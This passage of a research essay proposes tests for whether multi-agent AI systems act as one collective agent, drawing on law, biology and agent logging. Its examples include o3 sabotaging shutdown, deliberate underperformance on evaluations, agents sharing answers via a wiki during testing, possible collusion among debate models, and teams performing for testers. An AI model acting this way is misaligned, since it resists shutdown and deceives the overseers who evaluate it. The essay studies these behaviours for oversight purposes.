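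These were answers to hypothetical questions, and no copies interacted. The trained models' answers may only reflect what their new definitions implied. A model trained to define its end as the point when its weights no longer exist anywhere has an obvious reason to accept an identical replacement, but it might still come into conflict with that copy over a user's files.

A game in which players must give something up to cooperate would be a better test. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) studies self-recognition in a repeated public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. A tester could keep the players the same but tell some that the others are copies of them and the rest that the others are different models. Any difference in contributions would then come from what the players believed about each other.

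Arbel and colleagues cite shutdown tests by Palisade Research as a sign that some models care about their copies. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This may reflect concern for copies, but the prompt's dramatic wording could also have led the models to act out a struggle for survival. Testing an equally dramatic prompt that mentions other copies would help separate the two explanations.

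### Counting agents for legal liability

Arbel and colleagues want to count AI systems in order to hold the right party responsible. They call tracing an AI system's action to a human *thin identity*. Thin identity is enough when that person could have prevented the harm, but people use AI agents partly so that they don't have to make or check every decision. The law would therefore sometimes need to penalise the AI agents themselves. That requires *thick identity*, which divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals.

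Their example is a pair of twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, and the law should treat the twins as two agents. If both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law should treat them as one agent and punish both.

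The example suggests an experiment in which a tester takes computing time away from one copy of a model whenever a second copy breaks a rule, then checks whether the second copy behaves better. If it does, the two may share a goal that the penalty hinders. The tester would have to make it clear to the second copy that only the first will ever lose computing time, because otherwise the second might behave better to protect itself.

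Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The first AI manager would receive a secret digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as the right to spend up to $100. Any action taken with the A-corp's credentials would count as the A-corp's own, and the law would not recognise the individual agents inside it.

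They expect goals to line up with these boundaries without anyone having to measure those goals. Every agent needs resources, above all computing power, so a manager has good reason to give wide powers only to agents that share its goals. If it chooses badly, those agents will waste the A-corp's money or incur damages, and the A-corp will eventually be unable to pay for the computing its agents need. Over time, most surviving A-corps should be ones that pursue coherent goals.

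Human companies provide only partial support for this prediction about how A-corps would develop. They face similar pressures, but a profitable company can survive for decades while its departments fight over the budget. Selection also works through failures, and a failing A-corp could do serious harm before it runs out of money.

The proposal could also recreate the problem of the twins. If the same AI systems ran two A-corps, one could take illegal risks and go bankrupt while the other kept the profits. Arbel and colleagues think that registration and capital costs would discourage AI systems from creating many A-corps, and their proposal would let courts pursue the owners in cases of fraud. But human businesses already use chains of subsidiaries to hide who is responsible, despite similar costs. Arbel and colleagues list evasion by switching identities as an objection, but don't answer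 it directly.

It is also unclear whose goal an A-corp would pursue. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that human owners could take all the assets as dividends and close the company. The managers would therefore have to satisfy the owners to keep their resources, and the A-corp's behaviour might reflect the owners' goals more than those of any AI system. The proposal's record of who authorised what may be its most useful part for an observer, who could use it to list possible members and then test whether they share a goal.

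### How antitrust law decides when many are one

American courts have had to decide when several companies count as a single actor. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between separate parties that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone breaks the act only if it monopolises a market or threatens to. Conduct that is legal for a single actor can therefore be illegal when separate actors agree to it.

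The U.S. Supreme Court set out its test in *Copperweld* (1984). Copperweld wholly owned Regal, which made steel tubing. A former head of Regal started a rival business, and the firm that was going to supply the new company's tubing mill pulled out after Copperweld sent it a warning letter. The trial judge told jurors to consider, among other things, whether Copperweld and Regal had separate managers, offices, clients and bank accounts, and the jury found that the two had conspired.

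The Court reversed the verdict. It held that a parent and a wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire because they have "a complete unity of interest", and compared them to a team of horses with one driver. A parent may leave its subsidiary alone for years, but it can take full control at any moment if the subsidiary stops serving its interests. Regal had previously been a division of another company, and the Court saw no meaningful difference between how it operated as a division and how it operated as a subsidiary.

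The same reasoning led to the opposite result in the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). The league's 32 teams had licensed their names and logos through a jointly owned company since 1963. In 2000 they voted to allow exclusive licences, and Reebok received a ten-year licence to make headwear for every team. American Needle lost its licence and sued. The lower courts treated the teams as one actor for licensing, and the appeals court noted that no team can produce a football game by itself.

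The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Each team is a separately owned business that competes with the others for fans and players, and could compete with them to sell licences. The teams had given most of the licensing revenue to charity or shared it equally, but they could withdraw from the arrangement and had sometimes tried to. The New York Times quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying that operating jointly "in some sense" did not make the teams immune. The ruling allowed American Needle to challenge the licence as an agreement between separate parties, but didn't make the licence illegal.

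Both decisions depend on what would happen if the parties' interests diverged. Copperweld could overrule Regal, but a football team could pursue its own interests. That test is a better guide to unity than separate offices or smooth cooperation, and it applies fairly well to AI. Ten copies of a model that work for one company resemble Copperweld and Regal, while ten copies that work for ten competing companies resemble the football teams, even though their weights are identical.

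The comparison is weak where courts infer control from ownership. A company may own a hundred agents and have every right to direct them, but have little idea what they are doing. The doctrine would count them as one actor even if they were pursuing different goals. This suits its purpose of protecting competition, because agents inside one company do not compete with each other in the market. For the same reason, it treats a company's employees as one actor although they have private interests.

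Partial control is harder to classify. *Copperweld* left open whether a parent and a subsidiary it only partly owns count as a single entity. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *The Majority-Owned Venture* reports that many lawyers would once have treated a venture with a 51% owner as part of that owner's business, but that this became uncertain after *American Needle*. Lindsay (2019), an antitrust lawyer, calls parts of the single-entity question "vexing and unanswered". Most AI agents raise a similar problem, because the developer that trains the model, the company that deploys it and the user who instructs it each have only partial control.

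Who belongs to the group may also depend on the activity. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the US government asked the Court to consider whether the teams had merged a particular operation so completely that they no longer competed in it, without significantly affecting competition elsewhere. The Court found it unnecessary to adopt this test. The idea is still useful for AI agents, because agents with different owners might act as one when sharing a computing budget but compete in everything else. Similarly, ants in a colony can cooperate in foraging but conflict over the sex ratio of the colony's young.

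### General intelligence spread across many owners

A group of AI agents may have no common owner. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers how *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in such a group. In its scenario, called *patchwork AGI*, a network of specialist agents is general even though no single agent is. For instance, one agent might produce a financial report by asking a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combining the results. The network could become general gradually, or quite suddenly if someone introduced a better system for assigning tasks.

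Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways to organise the network. Agents can form a group like a firm, which may have beliefs and goals that differ from its members'. Or they can interact as people do in a financial market, where each follows its own incentives and prices combine their decisions. Tomašev and colleagues think the two could coexist, with automated firms trading in markets of agents.

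Either arrangement could produce abilities that no member has, but only the firm-like group is a natural candidate for a collective agent. The signs that Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for don't separate the two very well. One is that the network regularly solves problems none of its members could solve alone. Another is that some agents form stable clusters and communicate a lot within them. A trader and its regular suppliers could easily form such a cluster without any common goal.

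An observer could learn more by cutting the payment for one step, such as extracting the figures. In a market, the agent doing that step should leave for better-paid work unless the buyer raises its offer. In a firm, it should carry on as long as the firm needs the report. The result would be only suggestive, because a trader might also accept a temporary loss to keep a good customer.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a group may have less internal misalignment if its members are copies of one model. That seems plausible only when the copies work for the same person or company.

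Part of the case for patchwork AGI has weakened since 2025. Tomašev and colleagues argued that individual agents were too limited to be general, noting that most could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. Single agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The economic argument is less affected, because businesses may still prefer several cheap specialists to one expensive general model.

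### When is a person part of the group?

People can belong to these groups too. Tomašev and colleagues describe networks in which AI agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow expert tasks or physical work. They would still call such a network patchwork AGI, though in a weaker sense. An observer therefore has to ask what each person does for the group's goal, not just whether people are present.

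A product manager asks the coding team for a faster checkout page, a reviewer approves the code and customers use the page. The product manager is a *principal*, someone who gives the group its goal. If she decides that accessibility matters more than speed, the team should start pursuing accessibility. The reviewer is a member if he adjusts his work to serve the goal, for example by checking the code by hand when the automatic tests stop working. The customers are part of the environment because they aren't trying to make the page faster, although the team responds to what they do.

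One person can have more than one of these roles. If the product manager also notices problems and rewrites the agents' instructions, she is helping to achieve the goal as well as setting it. A tester can run the same disturbance twice, once with the manager free to send new instructions and once with her original instructions fixed. If the team recovers only when she can intervene, the agent that adapts includes her. This wider boundary is worth testing because, under biologists' rule, an organism must not be part of a larger group that is equally unified.

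A reviewer's approval is weaker evidence that he belongs to the group than it looks. A reviewer who must approve 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and may approve everything. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its decisions. The tester could check for this by inserting a few harmless changes that obviously slow the page down. If the reviewer approves them, he has little influence over whether the team achieves its goal.

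Philosophers and behavioural testers may disagree about people who don't know what they are contributing to. Suppose an AI agent hires a woman through an app to photograph a shop's shelves, as part of a plan to predict the shop's sales. On Pettit's view, she isn't a member of the group, because she doesn't knowingly play a part in it. A behavioural tester would look at what she does when the shelves are empty. If she sends a picture of them and collects her fee, she is more like a supplier. If she asks the staff when the next delivery is due, she is adapting her work to the plan, which she can do only if she has some idea of what it is.

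A person's role can also change without anyone announcing it. The product manager may begin by choosing the team's goals, then start accepting goals its agents propose, and finally spend her days on small jobs they assign her. The company's records would still list her as the person in charge. To check whether she is still a principal, the tester could ask her to request something the agents have not proposed and see whether the team's work changes.

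## Which tests could be run on a working multi-agent system?

Suppose the coding team now has ten coders, a manager agent and a human reviewer. They share a repository, which holds the web shop's files, and are still working on the checkout page. The reviewer approves each change before it reaches customers. Five coders have instructions to make the page faster, and the other five to make it easier for disabled customers to use.

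To test whether this team is one agent, a tester has to write down a goal that it might have. From the team's first month of work, the tester estimates that it tries to minimise

cost = loading time in milliseconds + 10 × number of accessibility problems

A team with this goal accepts a delay of up to 10 milliseconds (ms) to fix one accessibility problem. No member's instructions mention that rate, so if it keeps predicting what the team does, the rate may belong to the team as a whole. All figures for this team are invented.

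### What operators can already record

Much of the necessary data exists or is easy to collect. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records each agent's steps, its calls to models and other software, and the sender and recipient of each message. At the points where it records, the tool can also delay, shorten or delete a message, or make a piece of software fail. An operator can therefore run the same job with and without a disturbance and compare the two records.

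Such comparisons need many runs, because agents can do the same task differently each time. In ChatDev, a system of agents that write software, delaying one message by a second lengthened the whole run by 59 seconds on average, but by a median of under 7 seconds. A few very slow runs account for much of the average, and some of them might have been slow without the delay.

Most logs lack some of the information that matters for groups. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods usually record what each agent does but are less consistent in recording messages between agents, reasoning and permissions. Some programs reconstruct missing reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, but this would be poor evidence of a goal, since the goal may come from assumptions built into the program. *AgentTrace* (2026) instead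 records reasoning as the agent runs, along with its actions and their context.

Records can also be scattered. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which each agent writes its own log, and an operator has to join the logs to follow a request from one agent to the next. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues write in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw, because its instructions come from the task, the surrounding software and the model's provider.

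For the checkout team, the tester needs every agent's full instructions, the text of all messages, the files each agent read or changed, and the reviewer's decisions. People may intervene often. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of practitioners, found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Agents can now work alone for longer, but if the log leaves out the reviewer's decisions, the tester could still credit the agents with his corrections.

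A tester can copy a software team, unlike an ant colony. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) let agents interact for ten rounds, then continued each agent's real history in several different ways. The tester can likewise copy the repository and every agent's memory, then run many *branches* that differ only in one disturbance. Using copies also keeps the experiments away from real customers. The tester can't copy the reviewer, however, and he remembers earlier branches. The tester could assign several reviewers to branches at random, but twenty branches with 40 changes each, at five minutes per change, would take about 67 hours of reviewing.

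### What each criterion requires

| Criterion | Measure | Data | Comparison | Likeliest false positive | Likeliest false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and conflict | How often members help or undo one another's work | Action logs, members' instructions | Any larger group they belong to | Agents trade favours for separate users | Arguments that improve the work |
| Recovery | Share of a disturbance that the team reverses | Interventions, results | Same members without messages | Each member protects its own task | Nobody could notice the damage |
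| Consistent judgements | Contradictions across connected questions | Private and joint answers | Separate majority votes | One member decides everything | The team is still revising its view |
| Consistent choices | Contradictory trade-offs | Choices at varied prices | Random choices, one copy of the model | A fixed spending rule | The team learns during the test |
| Weighted sum of utilities | How well fixed weights predict choices | Members' utilities, joint choices | A stated rule for changing the weights | Members all want the same thing | A fair plan that breaks the formula |
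| Goal-directedness score | How well a stated goal predicts choices | Choices and available options | Random choices | Members' own goals imply the same choices | The team cannot affect the result |
| One-agent causal model | Error in predicting responses to changed members | Interventions on members' goals | A model of separate members | A utility function that fits anything | A poor summary of the group |
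| Synergy | Information that members carry only jointly | Long action logs | Shuffled logs, unconnected agents | Members' separate habits | Members usefully do the same thing |
| Informational boundary | How well a set of members predicts its own future | Long logs of members and surroundings | Larger and smaller sets | Anything regular, such as a clock | The wrong time step |
| Joint commitment | Whether members object when one quits | Messages, an intervention | An outside supplier quits | Annoyance at extra work | Members quietly take over |
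| Internal representation | Whether a goal shows in a model's activity | Model internals | The same model working alone | One member's private goal | A goal stored only in shared files |

Researchers have tried some of these tests on groups of language-model agents. Riedl measured synergy in groups of ten, and other experimenters have cut agents off from shared storage or added a misbehaving member. Most tests of consistent choice and of internal goals have used one model at a time. The goal-directedness score comes from simulated creatures in grid worlds. Jørgensen and colleagues have tried their one-agent causal model only on simulated countries, but they suggest using it on language models, for example to check whether AI systems meant to argue against each other, so that a judge can find the truth, have started to collude.

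Evidence on weighted sums comes mainly from human families, and some of the clearest examples of recovery come from insects. Nobody seems to have tested a team of AI agents for collective agency by asking it sets of connected questions. The biological criteria based on relatedness, selection within groups and irreversible castes require offspring and inherited traits, so they don't apply to a coding team.

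Five tests could be run on the checkout team. They adapt published methods, but four of the combinations are new proposals for this example: sending one offer to different members, recording who repairs sabotage, measuring a trade-off after complete turnover, and scoring rival models on branches with new disturbances.

### Connected questions

The team's policy is to adopt a change only if it is safe and saves enough time. The tester gives the manager and the ten coders different standards for judging safety and time saved, then privately asks each of the 11 agents about many possible changes. The tester keeps 30 changes that seven agents think are safe and seven think save enough time, but only three think meet both conditions. Separate majority votes on any of these changes would produce the discursive dilemma, in which the team votes that the change is safe and that it saves enough time,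 but also votes against adopting it.

The team answers the questions on different days. In the invented result, it avoids contradicting itself in 26 of the 30 cases, and in 24 of those the repository also matches what it decided. That would be good evidence of joint views, unless the manager alone is deciding or one copy of the model would give the same answers.

Questions with numerical answers are more informative, because the tester can measure the size of a contradiction. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that groups can contradict themselves when they take the average or median answer to connected numerical questions. Here three coders estimate how long the page spends waiting for the server and for the customer's browser:

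| | Server (ms) | Browser (ms) | Total (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Coder 2 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Coder 3 | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Median | 200 | 200 | 600 |

Each coder's figures add up, but the medians are inconsistent by 200 ms. A team that plans as one agent should notice this before it divides a time budget between the two parts. Averages would add up here, but they may be inconsistent when one figure is the product of others, such as when the number of buyers is the number of visitors times the share who buy.

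### The same offer to different members

The tester next offers the team a change that fixes one accessibility problem but slows the page by 12 ms. In 20 branches the offer goes to a coder responsible for speed, and in 20 others to a coder responsible for accessibility. At a rate of 10 ms per problem, the team should usually refuse, whoever receives the offer. The tester also offers a fix that slows the page by only 8 ms. The team should usually accept this one, so a team that refuses every offer won't pass.

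If the speed coders accept the 12 ms offer in 3 of 20 branches and the accessibility coders accept it in 17 of 20, each group is following its own instructions. If they accept it in 3 and 5 branches, the results would fit a single goal, but with so few branches, the true acceptance rates could still differ by as much as 35 percentage points.

This resembles the test of whether couples pool their income, and it needs much less data than a full search for contradictions across many budgets. A full search also needs the comparison with a single copy of the model, which should take each member's role in turn. *Revealed Rationality* reports that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 for consistency in simple choices between two goods, but that another study found much less consistency when models had roles such as "economist".

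### One member with a conflicting goal

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested how a team copes with a saboteur. Four copies of a GPT model made soup together in a video game, and one had secret instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. Depending on the experiment, the saboteur broke its promises, took over other players' jobs, or put ingredients where they slowed everyone down.

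The other players eventually named the saboteur in at least 88% of episodes, but this was often not enough to restore the team's output. They named it and described the problem in the same message in 61% of episodes with broken promises and only 31% with misplaced ingredients. Output clearly recovered only in the episodes with broken promises. Nearly half of the corrections to broken promises were messages in which a player changed its own plan, often to do the job itself. More suspicion also hurt teams without a saboteur, which produced 37.5% less when Heo and colleagues told players to work out who was causing problems.

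Every honest player had the job of making soup, so the experiment can't separate a team goal from three identical individual ones. The checkout team allows a sharper test because its coders have different jobs. The tester secretly instructs one coder to add large product photographs, which slow the page but don't make it less accessible:

| | Start (ms) | Slowest (ms) | End (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
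| Same agents without messages or manager | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| Full team | 800 | 890 | 815 |

In these invented figures, the full team reverses 75 of the 90 ms. The tester then checks who removed the photographs. The speed coders had their own reason to remove them, so it would be better evidence that the team's goal guides its members if accessibility coders also removed many without being asked.

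Real teams may do worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In a third of them, agents detected a fault but never removed its effects. The sample includes only failed runs, however, so it leaves out any team that repaired the damage and succeeded.

A lasting change in the result doesn't prove that the team is divided, because a single agent whose goal is a weighted sum of its members' goals could change in the same way. Shen and colleagues told some members of AI consultancies to ignore ethics, and the consultancies with more well-behaved members made more ethical but less profitable proposals. Either separate agents or a single agent with a weighted goal would produce this pattern. To tell them apart, the tester can look at parts of the page that the planted coder never touches. A new weighted goal should change the team's trade-offs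 there too.

### Replacing the members

A team's habits can outlast all its members even when the members have no common goal. In June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating discovered that they could edit a small public wiki and used it to pass answers to one another. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied 1,201 usernames from this episode. A typical username was active for two hours, but the pages stayed readable for much longer, and newcomers picked up names and phrases from them.

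De Marzo and colleagues found that an agent chose a page, a name or a wording about as often as that option appeared in what it could see. Simulated agents that did nothing but copy in this way and occasionally innovate reproduced most of the pattern. For example, 8.4% of pages attracted at least ten agents in the simulation, compared with 9.7% in reality. The researchers had to infer what the agents read, because nobody had logged it. Their models don't explain why agents wrote down answers that would mainly help others.

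The tester should therefore track the checkout team's trade-off between speed and accessibility, not its habits. In the invented result, the team accepts 10 ms per accessibility problem at first and 11 ms after fresh agents replace all ten coders. When the tester also replaces the manager and deletes its notes, the rate jumps to 25 ms, the rate a new team with the same instructions would choose. The manager or its notes seem to have preserved the old rate.

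The tester can then change the circumstances to see whether the newcomers are pursuing a goal or copying old work. The original team stored images inside the page because this saved 40 ms. After the coders have been replaced, the tester alters the server so that the same technique adds 40 ms. Coders that only copy will keep using it. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) takes a similar approach to social norms among AI agents, adding a hostile disruption to find out whether a norm is stable or has merely settled.

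### Predicting new choices

The tester can also compare several explanations directly. Each becomes a model that gives a probability to every option the team has. The tester fits the models to ordinary branches and then tests them on 20 branches with disturbances they haven't met. A model's score for each choice is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what the team actually did. With four options, random guessing scores −2. These are invented averages over 200 choices:

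| Model | Average score | Branches in which the one-goal model does better |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −2.00 | 20 of 20 |
| Members copy what they see | −1.40 | 18 of 20 |
| Members follow their own instructions | −1.10 | 15 of 20 |
| The manager decides alone | −0.95 | 11 of 20 |
| One goal for the whole team | −0.90 | |

The one-goal model scores 0.2 × 200 = 40 bits better than the separate-members model. This would favour it by about a trillion to one if the choices were independent, but choices in the same branch influence one another, so counting branches is safer. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 about 4% of the time. The manager model scores nearly as well as the one-goal model, and these data can't distinguish between them.

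Part of the team might also be one agent. *Theory of Minds* (2019) inferred from the moves of three players whether all of them, two of them or none were cooperating, and its estimates were close to human judgements. The inference gets harder with more members, because 12 members can divide into teams in more than four million ways. The tester would have to name a few plausible divisions beforehand, such as speed coders against accessibility coders.

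Messages can also help identify the goal. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) used the actions of a human and a robot, along with the human's instructions to the robot, to infer which gem they were trying to collect. With the checkout team, the tester should first fit the models to actions alone. If a model predicts well only when given the manager's instructions, the goal it infers may be the manager's rather than the team's.

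### Shared models and prompts

Copies of a model can look united without influencing one another, because shared training and prompts often lead them to the same mistakes, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) notes. They may also share default preferences, which models apply when their instructions leave a choice open, according to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026). In that paper's tests of risky choices, estimates of these preferences differed by nearly a factor of four between model families.

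As a control, the tester can build an artificial team from the logs by taking each coder from a different branch. These coders have the same model, prompts and task as a real team but did not interact with each other. If coders in the real team make matching choices 80% of the time and those in the artificial team 74%, interaction accounts for about six percentage points. The tester can also repeat the experiment with a team that mixes coders from several model families. A preference that belongs to the team should persist in the mixed team, unlike a default preference, which should change with the models.

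### A manager that uses the others as tools

A strong manager can make a team robust even if no other member cares about the result. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) cites an experiment in which faulty agents reduced performance by 5.5% in hierarchical teams and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. The drop may be smaller in hierarchical teams because managers catch mistakes, in which case it would be weak evidence about the members under them.

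Approvals from colleagues are weak evidence that the coders have any influence. In Shen et al.'s software teams, reviewing agents often ran existing tests and approved the work without comparing it with their own. One agent that had written a balanced news recommender approved a colleague's strategy for maximising misinformation.

The tester can change what one coder knows, as in the test for a dictator. The tester can also replay the manager's messages from another branch, so that the instructions no longer fit the situation. If the coders adapt and the page still improves, they are more than tools. If they follow the instructions anyway, the manager is probably the only agent that matters.

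### Short logs and the choice of group variable

The tester can estimate in advance how much a short log will exaggerate the links between agents. If two things are independent, and one has a possible states and the other b, N observations will on average suggest that they share about

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

of information. To keep this error below 0.01 bits for a result with two states, the tester needs about 72 observations of one coder with two states. Three coders together have eight states and need about 505 observations, and all ten have 1,024 states and need about 74,000. The observations should also be roughly independent, which successive edits to one file are not. For a single team, it is more realistic to study pairs of coders and combine many branches.

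Choosing the longest logs would bias the sample. Riedl's games ended when a group succeeded, so the groups that struggled had more time to develop complicated patterns of coordination. In one analysis, he used only the first ten rounds of each game. The tester could likewise use only the first ten changes in each branch.

The result also depends on how the tester summarises the team. Loading time, tests passed and tickets closed may each suggest a different goal. Wang and colleagues warn that records in the same format can mean different things. For example, a "completed" ticket might be one that an agent solved or abandoned. The tester should choose the main variable before seeing the results and also report the others. Kirgis and colleagues similarly advise deciding the purpose of an analysis first.

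### Agents that recognise a test

Kirgis and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high score in physics would bring a penalty, so it should deliberately answer incorrectly. In another case the model considered underperforming but then answered honestly, and nobody could have known from the answer that it had considered this. A team of agents that recognises a test could pretend to be unified or hide that it is, and one agent that suspects a test could message the others to warn them.

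The tester can search the reasoning and messages for signs that the agents suspect a test, though agents may not write everything down. The tester can also tell the team in half of the branches that a test is under way. If the results are the same in both halves, suspicion probably has little effect. The reviewer should agree to the tests in advance but not know when they will happen.

Accidents are useful tests because nobody staged them. If the shop's payment provider fails, the tester can compare the team's response with its response to a simulated failure. A team that protects the checkout page in the simulation but ignores the real failure may only have been performing for the tester.
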